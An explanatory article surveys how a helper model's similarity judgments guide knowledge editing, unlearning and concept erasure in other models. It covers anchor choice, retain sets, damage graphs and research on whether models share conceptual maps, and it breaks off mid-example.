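# When one AI model's sense of similarity guides the editing of another

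## What the helper model decides

A trained AI model, such as a chatbot or an image generator, stores what it learned in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers often need to change a small part of what a model has learned because a fact goes out of date, a person asks a company to delete personal data, or an artist objects to imitations. Retraining the model on corrected data would solve the problem, but this is usually too expensive for a large model, so researchers have developed methods that alter the trained model instead.

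Many of these methods depend on knowing which concepts are alike. A developer who wants an image generator to stop drawing cats presumably wants it to stop drawing Siamese cats too, but to keep drawing dogs. In *CRCE*, Xue, Moroshko and colleagues (2025) ask a language model to list the related concepts to remove and the ones to keep. The language model is the helper model, because its judgments of similarity or relevance guide a change to another model. The generator is the edited model. A mistake in the helper's lists can make the generator lose or keep the wrong concepts.

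### Three ways to change a trained model

Knowledge editing replaces one fact with another. The developer supplies a set of questions with new answers. In *Editing as Unlearning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) say the edited model should give the new answers to these questions and answer every other question exactly as before. In their example, "Donald Trump" replaces "Joe Biden" as the answer to who is president of the United States.

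Unlearning removes knowledge from a model. The developer divides the training data into a forget set, the examples whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, the examples whose behaviour should stay. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) distinguishes exact unlearning, which trains a fresh model on the retain set alone, from approximate unlearning, which starts from the existing model and tries to reach the same result without retraining. Only approximate unlearning is practical for large language models. Unlearning is closely related to knowledge editing, and Li and colleagues treat it as an edit whose new answer is a refusal such as "I don't know".

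Concept erasure does something similar to image generators. A text-to-image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps, with a text prompt steering each step. *ACE* (2025) describes concept erasure as modifying such a model after training so that it can no longer generate a target concept, which may be an object, person or artistic style. Most methods change the model's weights, but some instead alter the encoded prompt before it enters the generator. *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (Dai, Zou and colleagues, 2026) alters the prompt.

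### How similarity becomes a number

Models represent a word or an image as an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a set of coordinates. Cosine similarity compares two embeddings by the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The numerator multiplies matching coordinates and adds the products, and the denominator is the product of the two lengths. For example, three invented embeddings might have two coordinates each: English springer (4, 3), English setter (3, 4) and garbage truck (4, −3). Each has length 5, so the denominator is 25 for every pair. The similarity is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96 for springer and setter, (16 − 9)/25 = 0.28 for springer and truck, and (12 − 12)/25 = 0 for setter and truck. The measure runs from −1 to 1 and ignores length, so doubling the springer's coordinates to (8, 6) would not change its similarity to the other two.

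Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, and they reflect training data rather than dictionary definitions. CLIP, a model trained on images paired with their captions, supplies the text encoder for the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.4, and many erasure methods use it to measure similarity. Xue and colleagues measured straight-line distances between CLIP embeddings. "Dog" was 0.419 from "cat" and 0.466 from "pig", but 0.533 from "service dog" and 0.539 from "guide dog". A method that erased every concept within 0.5 of "dog" would therefore erase "cat" and "pig" but keep "service dog" and "guide dog".

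### The objective that most methods share

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SELECT*, reduce a broad family of erasure methods to one formula. Write *old* for the behaviour of the original model and *new* for that of the edited one. Let t be the target, a the anchor (the replacement concept towards which the edit redirects the target), and R the set of concepts to keep. The method looks for the change to the weights that makes this sum as small as possible:

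D(new(t), old(a)) + λ × D(new(R), old(R))

D measures how far apart two behaviours are. The first term is small when the edited model responds to the target the way the original model responded to the anchor. The second term penalises any change on the retained concepts, and λ sets the weight of that penalty.

In a diffusion model, D can be the squared difference between two noise predictions, as in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025). The frozen original model receives a noisy image and the anchor's name. A copy receives the same image and the target's name, and training adjusts the copy until the two predictions agree. When Bui and colleagues raised λ from 0.01 to 2 in their own version of the objective, preservation improved steadily and erasure got worse.

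The formula also fits unlearning by refusal, where the refusal is the anchor. It does not fit gradient ascent, an older unlearning method that trains a model to do worse on the forget set without specifying a target. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that methods that only suppress an answer often leave gibberish or harmful fabrications in its place.

### Where a judgment has to come in

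Once somebody has fixed t, a and R, and chosen examples to stand for them, the rest is optimisation. The formula gives no help with fixing them. Someone or something has to answer four questions:

- Destination: what should the model produce instead of the target?
- Extent: which other expressions and inputs fall under the edit?
- Protection: which concepts belong in R?
- Relevant data: which examples represent the knowledge to remove and the knowledge to keep?

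The choice of replacement answer matters even when the aim is only to remove information. Hossain and Kagal (2025), in *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tried three replacements: the word "dummy", a wrong answer, and an evasive answer written by GPT-4. With the editing method ROME, "dummy" made the model forget adequately but greatly reduced its general ability, while the other two left the model unable to answer some prompts at all.

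How far an erasure should extend depends partly on what the developer wants. *DyME* (2025) illustrates this with targets that widen from the character Mickey Mouse to the series Mickey Mouse Clubhouse to the whole Disney brand. It also depends on language. Dai and colleagues point out that a request to erase "mammal" should cover "a poodle running in the park", though the prompt never mentions mammals, but should not cover a baseball bat, though "bat" can also mean a mammal. If the request is to erase "rose", it is unclear what to do with a prompt for a flower, which is the broader term.

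Protection is harder because nobody can list everything a model ought to keep. Peleg and colleagues argue that the retain set in effect defines the forget set, because anything left out of it is at risk of being erased. They had models unlearn the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster, using training data in which the word "Challenger" appeared only among the things to forget. They then asked the models which letter in "Challenger" is the first to appear a second time. With every method they tested except their own, the models answered incorrectly or returned gibberish.

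*What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) notes that all unlearning methods need someone to first identify the unwanted knowledge and turn it into examples. Researchers write the examples by hand, generate them, collect real books and news articles, or draw on the original training corpus, which outsiders often cannot get. The choice of examples can matter as much as the algorithm. Peleg and colleagues ran the same methods on two training sets for the Challenger topic, an older one and their own. The untouched model's accuracy on knowledge to be kept was 51.1%. After training with an unlearning method called GradDiff, it was 23.8% with the older set and 45.2% with theirs. A similar choice arises before training, when a quality filter, a classifier that scores documents or images, determines what enters the training set.

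### Erasing the English springer

Bui and colleagues use the English springer, a breed of spaniel, as their running example. They generated 500 images for each of 25 concepts and counted how many had the right label among an image classifier's top five guesses. Before any edit, 97.8% of the springer images did.

Redirecting "English springer" to an empty prompt reduced its score to zero, but also sharply lowered the scores of the four related dog breeds in the test. Redirecting it to a synonym preserved the other breeds but was the least effective at removing springers. "Dog", the obvious choice, still lowered the related breeds' scores somewhat. Redirecting the springer to a close relative, the Clumber spaniel, preserved the other breeds best.

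The helper model can also affect how much is erased. To find synonyms for "English springer", Bui and colleagues consulted ChatGPT, an online thesaurus and Google image search. They kept an expression if the classifier put "English springer" among its top five guesses for more than half of the resulting images. The list included "springer spaniel", but also "Welsh springer spaniel" and "English cocker spaniel", which are separate breeds. For the Welsh springer, the classifier's first guess was "English springer" only 2.5% of the time. Bui and colleagues used these lists to pick synonym anchors and to test erasure, not to widen it. A developer who treated this one as a list of coreferences, meaning other expressions that should be erased with the target, would also delete the Welsh springer and English cocker when asked to delete only the English springer.

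The choice of retain set also changes the outcome. Across the 500 springer images, the classifier had Clumber spaniel among its ten best guesses 315 times, English setter 160 times and Border collie 39 times. Since the damage from an erasure falls mostly on close relatives, a retain set of Clumber spaniels and setters applies the penalty to classes that are likely to be damaged. A retain set of aeroplanes and pianos would also fit the formula, but it would protect very little. If a helper put the English cocker spaniel on both the erase list and the retain list, the two terms would pull the same weights in opposite directions, and the result would depend on λ.

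Finally, the developer may work from pictures and let the classifier assemble the forget set. A strict rule that accepts only pictures for which the classifier's first guess is "English springer" would reject about one in thirteen of the images the generator produced for that prompt. A loose rule that accepts the label anywhere in the top ten guesses would probably also include Clumber spaniels, because the two labels often appear together.

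### Why people delegate, and what else they could do

A person could answer all four questions for one dog breed in an afternoon, but erasure jobs are often larger. *ACE* credits an earlier method, MACE, with removing 100 concepts from one model, and Zhang and colleagues erase a hundred celebrities while trying to keep a hundred others. Xue and colleagues attach 15 coreferences and 15 protected concepts to every target, so a hundred targets would need 3,000 entries. They use a language model to compile these lists because doing it manually takes too much time and labour. Han, Ge and colleagues (2025) add in *GrOCE* that unwanted concepts appear unpredictably, so no list of them stays complete.

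There is also no agreed hierarchy of concepts. The closest is WordNet, a database of English words that people arranged from general to specific. Dai and colleagues use it to place "poodle" under "mammal", but they had to block its most general categories because these make "car" and "apple" count as related. WordNet also lacks style and brand names, so they use CLIP similarity for those. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026) uses helper models to build the whole hierarchy. It groups concepts by CLIP similarity and has GPT-4o name each group, such as "bird" for jay, macaw and bald eagle. Researchers can be inconsistent when they sort concepts themselves. Zhang and colleagues want anchors that are siblings of the target rather than look-alikes, but they class the dachshund as a look-alike of the corgi in one experiment and use it as the corgi's sibling anchor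 in another. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) still lists deciding what to erase and what to preserve among the field's open problems.

The simplest alternative to a helper is to use one fixed anchor for every target, such as an empty prompt, "a photo", "sky" or "ground". This takes no extra work, but the anchor isn't chosen to suit the target. Lists written by people are the most accountable option, and people can combine them with a helper's drafts. For the Challenger data, Gemini 3 Pro extracted the facts to forget, ChatGPT checked them and the researchers reviewed the result. Zhang and colleagues, who let the language model DeepSeek propose anchors, warn that language-model scoring may carry over semantic biases, so they rank the proposals with separate numerical tests, though one of these tests uses another language model, BERT.

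Another option is to get the answers from the edited model itself. Li and colleagues have a language model write its own refusals before the edit. Han and colleagues compute cosine similarities in the generator's own text encoder and suppress a cluster of related concepts along with the target. In their experiments they always add the eight highest-scoring concepts, although some targets surely have far more close relatives than others. Bui and colleagues search for the anchor during training, favouring concepts that the edit disturbs most. To limit computation, they search only the 100 candidates closest to the target. For artistic styles those candidates came from ChatGPT, so the search was still limited to a helper model's suggestions.

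## What a conceptual map is, and whether two models share one

A model's conceptual map is the pattern of which concepts it treats as the same, close or unrelated. A search that starts from a helper's suggestions works only if the helper and the edited model have roughly the same map. A model doesn't store this map as a list, so researchers have to infer it by asking the model for related concepts, measuring distances between its embeddings, or editing the model and seeing what else changes. These methods often give different results.

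### Asking a model for related concepts

Asking the model is the quickest method, and it works even when a company keeps the model's weights secret. Xue and colleagues used ChatGPT-o1 to list the concepts to erase and the concepts to keep, and had it rate each one from "Very High" to "Very Low". For "horse", it gave "mare" and "stallion" the top rating but rated "thoroughbred" and "Arabian horse" low, although every thoroughbred is a horse. This may be because the instructions specified an order by "relevance or confidence", which are different things. For the animal "bat", the concepts to keep include "owl" and "flying squirrel" but also "angel" and "fairy", presumably because they all fly.

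A model's answer also depends on what it is asked. Bui and colleagues asked ChatGPT for 100 objects that resemble a concept but are not that concept. For "church", it suggested "chapel", among others, but "chapel" is also on their list of synonyms for "church", which they compiled partly with ChatGPT. An image classifier's first guess was "church" for 80% of the images generated from "chapel" and 84.4% of those generated from "church", so it barely distinguished the two.

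### Measuring distances between embeddings

Embeddings give a number for every pair of concepts, and nobody has to phrase a question. Xue and colleagues published the CLIP similarities between "dog" and all 30 entries on ChatGPT-o1's lists. Some of them are:

| Expression | ChatGPT-o1's list | Cosine similarity to "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| family dog | erase | 0.9213 |
| puppy | erase | 0.9122 |
| cat | keep | 0.9122 |
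| pig | keep | 0.8913 |
| wolf | keep | 0.8734 |
| service dog | erase | 0.8580 |
| hound | erase | 0.8377 |
| domestic cat | keep | 0.8212 |

"Cat" and "puppy" are equally close to "dog" to four decimal places, and "cat" is closer than 11 of the 15 expressions on the erase list. No cut-off separates the two lists, because one low enough to include "hound" would also include "cat", "pig", "wolf", "fox", "dingo" and "goat".

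Straight-line distance ranks the concepts in the same order as cosine similarity, because the squared distance equals 2 − 2 × cosine when every embedding has length 1. For "cat", a cosine of 0.9122 gives a distance of 0.419.

Similarity measured this way also depends partly on wording. "Cat" scores 0.9122 and "domestic cat" only 0.8212, although the two usually refer to the same animal.

### Erasing each concept and recording the damage

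The most direct method is to change the model and observe the effect. Bui and colleagues did this with NetFive, a test set of 25 concepts drawn from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They started from five concepts: English springer, garbage truck, French horn, church and cassette player. To complete each group, they chose four related concepts from the labels that appeared most often among a classifier's ten best guesses, so the groups already depend on another model's judgment of similarity. The concepts in some groups are much more closely related than in others. "Monastery" was among the ten guesses for 445 of the 500 church images, whereas "projector" was among them for only 9 of the cassette player images.

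They then erased each concept in turn from Stable Diffusion v1.4, always redirecting it to an empty prompt, and tested all 25 concepts in each edited model. With the same top-five score as for the springer, the damage that erasing concept e does to concept j is:

damage(e, j) = score of j before the edit − score of j after erasing e

The results form a damage graph, a table with one row for each erased concept and one column for each concept the erasure might damage. Filling it takes 25 × 25 × 500 = 312,500 images.

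The damage was mostly local. Erasing a dog breed strongly affected other dog breeds but not trucks or most instruments. Erasing "Taylor Swift", "Van Gogh", "gun" or "nudity", none of which belongs to the 25, did little harm to most of the 25. The scoring rule makes the damage look somewhat more contained than it is, because an image passes if the right label is anywhere in the top five. When Bui and colleagues used stricter measures, such as the classifier's confidence, they detected weak damage to more distant concepts.

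"Bell cote", a small structure that holds church bells, and "oboe" broke the pattern because their scores fell whichever concept Bui and colleagues erased. This is probably because many of their images only just pass the test, so a slight change to the weights is enough to make them fail. Even the original model's images of these two concepts passed only about 60–80% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for most other concepts, and one failed "oboe" image shows a man with no oboe. Images of English springers pass almost every time, so they can get worse by more before the score drops. If only the classifier's first guess counts, the score for "oboe" fell by more than 30 percentage points in every case.

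Erasing A can also harm B more than erasing B harms A, so the graph is asymmetric. For example, erasing the springer damages the bell cote, but erasing the bell cote should leave the springer almost untouched, because the two are unrelated and the springer is robust. Small differences between the two directions may be noise, since two scores near 70%, each from 500 images, can differ by five or six points by chance.

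No ordinary distance can reproduce this asymmetry, because the distance from "oboe" to "saxophone" is the same as the distance back, and cosine similarity is symmetric too. A better prediction needs at least one more number for each concept, such as its fragility. Suppose damage is closeness times fragility, the two instruments have a closeness of 0.5, and "oboe" has a fragility of 0.8 and "saxophone" 0.2. Erasing "saxophone" would then take 40 points from "oboe", and erasing "oboe" would take 10 from "saxophone". A developer can easily get a rough estimate of fragility by scoring each concept in the unedited generator, without erasing anything. A helper's similarity scores don't contain this information, so it has to come from the generator.

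Editing can also reveal associations that a sensible list would miss. Xue and colleagues erased the Joker from an image generator, together with other expressions for him that a language model had supplied, including "Gotham City antagonist". That phrase is a fair description of the Joker, but afterwards the generator could no longer draw Batman properly. Xue and colleagues think erasing the phrase damaged Batman too because the generator ties "Gotham City" so strongly to him.

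### The claim that models converge

Few developers could build a full damage graph, because the same procedure would take 500 million images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. A helper's map would be a practical substitute if different models had nearly the same map, and some researchers think their maps are becoming more alike. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects, and the shadows here stand for data such as photographs and sentences.

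Part of the argument is mathematical. Contrastive models learn to tell pairs that occur together from random pairs. Huh and colleagues show that in an idealised world, the similarity between two embeddings in such a model approaches this quantity, up to a constant:

log [ P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

Suppose dogs appear in 10% of scenes and leashes in 5%. If they were unrelated, they would appear together in 0.5% of scenes. If they appear together in 4%, the ratio of the actual rate to the expected rate is 8, and its logarithm is about 2.1. For unrelated things, the ratio is 1 and the logarithm is 0. Photographs and captions of the same scenes should give the same numbers, and so the same map.

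This may explain CLIP's odd distances, because CLIP is a contrastive model. Cats and dogs appear in the same homes and in similar captions, while service dogs appear in other settings. A map based on which things occur together will not always match one based on which things are of the same kind.

Huh and colleagues give further reasons to expect convergence: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. When they compared 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks were more similar to each other. They also compared vision models with language models, using captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the ten nearest images in the vision model and the ten captions nearest to its own caption in the language model, then counted how many of the ten images had their captions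 among the ten captions. The average share that matched is called mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. Better language models had more overlap with vision models.

The overlap was still only 0.16 out of a possible 1, or fewer than two neighbours in ten. Chance would give about 0.01 with 1,024 items. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 means strong agreement plus noise or poor agreement. They also acknowledged that their proof assumes that every observation captures everything about the event behind it. Photographs and captions do not meet this assumption, since some ideas, such as a belief in free speech, are hard to photograph.

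### What the similarity scores capture

Whether two models count as sharing a conceptual map depends on how researchers compare their maps. Neighbour overlap depends only on which items are closest to each other. Another popular measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole table of similarities, so it also depends on how close the items are.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger models can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to shared knowledge. Embeddings with more coordinates look more alike under CKA, even when they are random. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so models with more layers have more chances to get a high score by luck.

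Their correction is to shuffle the captions so that images and text no longer belong together, and then to compute the score again. They repeat this many times and take a threshold τ that a shuffled score rarely exceeds. The corrected score is:

(score − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if the score is below τ

With a threshold of 0.25, a raw score of 0.40 is corrected to 0.15/0.75 = 0.20. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between neighbour overlap and ability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which items are near each other but not on the distances between them. They named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student.

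In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) objected that this comparison changes two things at once, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and uses them. They therefore added a global measure that ignores distances. It connects all the items with the shortest possible network of links, known as a minimum spanning tree, and counts the links two models share. This overlap also remained after the correction and generally rose with ability. However, the measure is still partly local. The tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links are nearest-neighbour links.

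You and colleagues then gave each shared link less weight if the two models disagreed about its length:

weight = exp( −|log(length in X) − log(length in Y)| / t )

They varied t from 1, which is tolerant, to 0.0001, which is very strict. If one model puts two items 0.5 apart and the other 0.4, the weight is 0.8 when t is 1 but practically zero when t is 0.01. As they made the test stricter, the scores fell and the advantage of more capable models shrank. This is a problem for any method that applies one model's distance threshold to another. A ranking is safer to transfer than a threshold such as "everything within 0.5 of dog".

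*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) arranges these competing measures from strict to loose and proposes to describe what two models share by the set of tests they pass. This seems more useful than a single verdict on whether models converge. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more basic objection that alignment scores may partly reflect spurious correlations, and that matching patterns do not establish that two models represent the same reality. It calls for a more active analysis based on tasks. Editing a model and recording the damage is arguably a step in that direction. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that researchers also don't agree on what models would converge on.

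### Broad categories and close neighbours

Two models can agree on broad categories and still disagree about which concepts within a category are most alike. A developer who wants to erase the English springer needs a helper mainly for these finer distinctions, because the hard decisions concern spaniels and setters. Suppose two models both place NetFive's five dog breeds close together and far from everything else, but one puts the Clumber spaniel closest to the springer and the other puts the Border collie closest. In both models, the springer's four nearest neighbours are the other four dogs, so a researcher who compares all four finds an overlap of 1. If the researcher compares only the single nearest neighbour, the overlap is 0.

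Real models show a similar effect. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) points out that comparing ten neighbours out of 1,024 items is a coarse test, because ten is about 1% of the collection. Two models may pick the same neighbour because such a small collection contains nothing closer. With more items to choose from, a vision model may match a car to another car in the same pose, while a language model matches the car's caption to one about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for the ten nearest neighbours, and from 0.058 to 0.001 for the single nearest one. The overlap stayed stable when they always compared the nearest 1% of the collection.

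Even with the large collection, pairs of vision models and pairs of language models had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62, so the collection's size did not make the test impossible. Models that learn from the same kind of data therefore share a good deal of fine structure, though roughly four to six of every ten neighbours still differ.

Koepke and colleagues also found that the link between ability and alignment levels off for recent language models on tests of reasoning and knowledge. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) suspected that this was because the Wikipedia captions are short and noisy. When they used detailed captions written by people, the correlation between alignment and a general knowledge test was 0.66 across 21 language models, compared with 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions. The correlation was still 0.59 after another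 model cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length. The overlap itself also rose, from 0.143 for their best pair on the Wikipedia captions to over 0.3 on two sets with better captions. For models of the same kind, it is about 0.5.

So the trend has probably not ended, and poor captions hid some of it. But Herbst and colleagues also compared ten neighbours among 1,024 items, so their higher scores still measure broad agreement. Better descriptions do not seem to close the gap at the fine level. When Koepke and colleagues wrote longer captions for ImageNet photographs, agreement between vision and language models stopped improving once the captions reached 100 to 250 words, and it stayed well below the agreement between two vision models.

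One of their results is more encouraging for helpers. They ranked pairs of images by distance in each model and correlated the rankings. Across the whole collection, the correlation between vision and language models was only 51–58% as high as between two vision models, but within single classes it was 77–85% as high. Language models therefore capture some of the similarity ranking among images of the same class, at least when they read a long description of each image. A helper that works from a bare name such as "English springer" has much less information.

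Models' maps also agree only partly with people's, which matters because a person usually decides what an edit is for. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (2025) matched the objects in each model's map to those in a map built from human similarity judgments, using only the pattern of distances. The best CLIP models matched an object to one in the right category about half the time. Vision models trained without any language did poorly even with these broad categories. When agreement with people matters, a helper that has learned from language may be the better choice, even though a vision model may be closer to an image generator in its fine structure.

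A developer can reasonably trust a helper to separate dogs from trucks, but its choice among spaniels needs a check against the edited model. The convergence experiments bear only indirectly on editing, because they compare embeddings of images and captions, whereas a developer often uses a chatbot's written list to predict damage in an image generator. Bui and colleagues came closer to a direct test by repeating their erasures on Stable Diffusion v2.1, a later version of the generator with different training data. The damage was again local and asymmetric. "Bell cote" was still fragile, but the other fragile concept was now "projector" instead of "oboe". Even a developer using a damage graph from an earlier version of the same generator would have got one of the two fragile concepts wrong.

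## Choosing the replacement concept in image models

An image generator still has to draw something when a prompt names an erased concept, and the replacement concept, or anchor, largely determines what it draws. If a developer redirects "English springer" to "Clumber spaniel", a request for a springer should produce something like a Clumber. The choice of anchor also affects the rest of the model, because each anchor requires a different change to weights that many concepts share.

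Many methods still use one general anchor for a whole class of targets. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) redirects every celebrity to "person" and relies on the user for anchors such as "cartoon" for Mickey Mouse and "cat" for Grumpy Cat. Other researchers have tested whether an anchor chosen for each target works better, and whether a helper model can choose it.

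### Seven replacements for one target

Bui and colleagues took one target from each of NetFive's five groups and erased it seven times, using a different anchor each time. The anchors were a synonym, two related concepts, a broader category, two unrelated concepts and an empty prompt. After each edit, they scored all 25 concepts with the same top-five test as before.

As with the English springer, a synonym erased the least in all five groups, and of the other anchors, a close relative preserved the most. For "garbage truck", both "moving van" and "school bus" worked well. The two unrelated concepts did about as much damage as the empty prompt, so an anchor with a clear meaning is no safer than an empty one if that meaning is far from the target.

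A broader category, though the intuitive choice, was a worse replacement than a close relative. Redirecting "French horn" to "musical instrument horn" still lowered the scores of other instruments, and the erasure was weaker. Bui and colleagues give figures of 83% for "garbage truck" redirected to "truck", 91% for the French horn and 78% for "cassette player" redirected to "audio device". These are presumably the falls in the target's score, not what remained of it, because they call the loss of erasing power small. If so, about 16%, 9% and 19% of the images still passed as the target. Broader categories remain popular, and *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) uses a GPT-5.3 model to pick them.

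### Why a close relative works best

The training procedure suggests an explanation, because it corrects only the difference between the edited model's prediction for the target and the original model's prediction for the anchor. An English springer and a Clumber spaniel have the same general shape and appear in similar settings, so most of the difference lies in coat, colour and build, and the correction mainly affects those features.

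With an empty prompt or "French horn" as the anchor, the two predictions differ in nearly everything, including the features that all dogs share. The edit changes those features too, which damages the model's images of other breeds. With a synonym as the anchor, the two predictions are almost the same, so the edit changes little and the model still generates springers. Bui and colleagues did not test this mechanism directly, but it fits their results. It explains the result for "dog" less well, since "dog" is not a distant concept. Perhaps the generator's typical "dog" looks less like a springer than a Clumber does.

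Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) separately reached nearly the same rule in *AdvAnchor*, that a good anchor shares as much as possible with the target except the features that identify it. They had ChatGPT suggest several anchors for each target, from the closest type to the least similar, and found that closer anchors usually preserved more of the model's other abilities. They then replaced the single words with descriptions. Descriptions that listed features the anchor shared with the target, but left out the target's defining features, usually erased the target better and preserved other abilities better than the other versions.

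### Searching for the anchor during the edit

Choosing such an anchor by hand is slow when there are many targets, so Bui and colleagues automated the choice in a method called Adaptive Guided Erasure. It uses this sum, where t is the target and a the anchor, as before:

D(new(t), old(a)) + λ × D(new(a), old(a))

The anchor is the only concept to keep here, whereas the general objective keeps a larger set. The method alternates between adjusting the anchor to maximize the sum and adjusting the model's weights to minimize it. Researchers call this a minimax problem.

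Making the sum large favors useful anchors in two ways. The first term is large when the anchor looks different from what the edited model currently draws for the target, which rules out synonyms. The second is large when the edit has changed the anchor concept. Edits mostly damage concepts near the target, so the concepts that change most are usually its close relatives. The weight adjustment then repairs the damaged concept that the search has found.

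The terms also oppose each other, because the first alone would select the most distant concept available. The second is zero for every anchor at the start, when the edited and original models are still identical, so it can't help distinguish between anchors until the edit has begun to do damage.

A search like this needs small adjustments, but a word can't be changed gradually from "setter" to "collie". Bui and colleagues therefore represent the anchor as a weighted mixture of the embeddings of many candidates. The Gumbel-Softmax function keeps nearly all the weight on a few of them. The method adjusts the mixture once per training step, for 1,000 steps. Mixing embeddings does not always blend the pictures, however. When Bui and colleagues moved gradually from the embedding of "English springer" to that of "Border collie", the picture switched abruptly between 40% and 50% collie.

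In the main test on objects, Adaptive Guided Erasure was used to erase five of ten easily recognised classes at once while keeping the other five. Averaged over four such tasks, 95.7% of images for the erased classes no longer had the erased label among the classifier's top five predictions. For the classes to keep, 95.6% of images still had the right label, compared with 97.6% before the edit. The earlier method that best preserved these classes scored 79.9%, with nearly the same erasure rate. Adaptive Guided Erasure was weaker against synonyms of the erased classes, succeeding for 62.3% of images compared with 84.7% for MACE.

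The search uses the model being edited and needs no language model, but somebody has to supply the list of candidates. Bui and colleagues compared four lists, cutting each to the 100 entries closest to the target by the cosine similarity of their text embeddings:

| Source of the candidates | Images without the erased label (%) | Images with the preserved label (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet's 1,000 classes | 93.48 | 94.40 |
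| 3,000 common English words | 87.68 | 85.40 |
| CLIP's own vocabulary | 84.96 | 87.56 |
| ChatGPT's suggestions | 41.84 | 96.49 |

ChatGPT's list preserved the most, but the classifier still recognized 58% of the images for erased classes as those classes. ChatGPT had listed things that resemble the target, and for "church" the search settled on "chapel", "altar room" and "shrine". The first term of the formula is meant to keep the search away from near-synonyms, but it can't help much when the list offers few alternatives. With the ImageNet list, the search began near the target and moved to less related concepts, which erased more. That list may have had an advantage, because the classifier sorts images into the same 1,000 classes.

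Here the helper's suggestions clearly weakened the edit, even though the edited model made the final choice. But for artistic styles, using ChatGPT's list erased the target about as well as using common English words and preserved other styles better, so Bui and colleagues used it there.

### Anchors without names

Some methods avoid the list by constructing an anchor that doesn't correspond to any word. Zhao and colleagues add a small change to the target's embedding, then adjust that change until the generator's predictions for the altered and original embeddings no longer point in the same direction. The altered embedding stays close to the original but no longer makes the generator draw the target.

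In tests on nine object classes, one version of this method reduced a classifier's accuracy on the erased class from 90.5% to 3.1% on average, and its accuracy on other classes from 90.5% to 85.7%. With an older method that redirects targets to broader categories, accuracy was 16.8% on the erased class and 82.5% on the others. Some targets were harder to erase. After the same version of the newer method was used to erase Van Gogh's style, a classifier still recognised the style in 34% of the images.

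*GRACE* (2026) uses simple geometry instead of a search. It takes the CLIP embeddings of a training prompt and of the target, both with length 1, and subtracts the part of the prompt that points towards the target:

anchor = prompt − (prompt · target) × target

It then rescales the anchor to length 1 and trains the generator to produce images that match it in CLIP's image space. The subtraction can remove much of the prompt. If the prompt and the target have a cosine similarity of 0.9, the anchor's similarity to the original prompt is only √(1 − 0.81), or about 0.44. CLIP acts as the helper here, since its map determines which parts of the prompt count as the target, and no language model proposes a replacement.

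Anchors without names are also harder to check. A developer who sees "chapel" as the anchor for "church" can spot the problem before the edit begins. If the anchor is a list of several hundred numbers, the developer has to generate images from it to find a similar problem.

### How SELECT picks a sibling

Zhang and colleagues choose a named anchor before the edit, so developers can use it with different editing methods. They look for a sibling of the target, a concept in the same parent category whose defining features are incompatible with the target's. A dog is a sibling of a cat, but a kitten is not. Their method, SELECT, has three stages.

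Zhang and colleagues first prompt the language model DeepSeek to propose siblings at a similar level of detail to the target, excluding synonyms, subtypes and broader terms. They then remove duplicates and any candidates that contain the target's name or conflict with another target.

Next, SELECT checks how far each candidate shares the target's usual contexts. Zhang and colleagues had noticed that context can bring an erased concept back. After they erased "blood", a prompt that mentioned "red", "wound" and "stain" could still produce blood stains. DeepSeek therefore lists words that people associate with the target. BERT, an older and much smaller language model that predicts missing words, estimates how likely each of these words is to fill the gap in sentences such as "A key visual cue of a corgi is …". Let S(x) be the average probability for the target's most strongly associated words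 in sentences about x. The score for a candidate a and a target t is:

U(a, t) = S(a) / S(t)

A low score means the candidate shares few of the target's associations. SELECT keeps a fixed number of the lowest-scoring candidates.

Finally, it checks how naturally each remaining candidate fits into prompts written for the target. It uses perplexity (PPL), a measure of how surprising a language model finds a piece of text. Natural sentences have low perplexity. For each prompt p, SELECT replaces the target with the candidate and computes:

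CoS(a, t) = average over prompts of [ PPL(p) / PPL(p with a in place of t) ]

The candidate with the highest score becomes the anchor. The next best join the retain set, so the editor tries to leave them unchanged.

As an example, suppose the target is the English springer and DeepSeek proposes three other breeds. All the numbers here are invented. The first three rows give BERT's probabilities for three associated words:

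| | English springer | Clumber spaniel | Beagle | Border collie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ears" | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| "hunting" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| "spots" | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Average, S | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| U | | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

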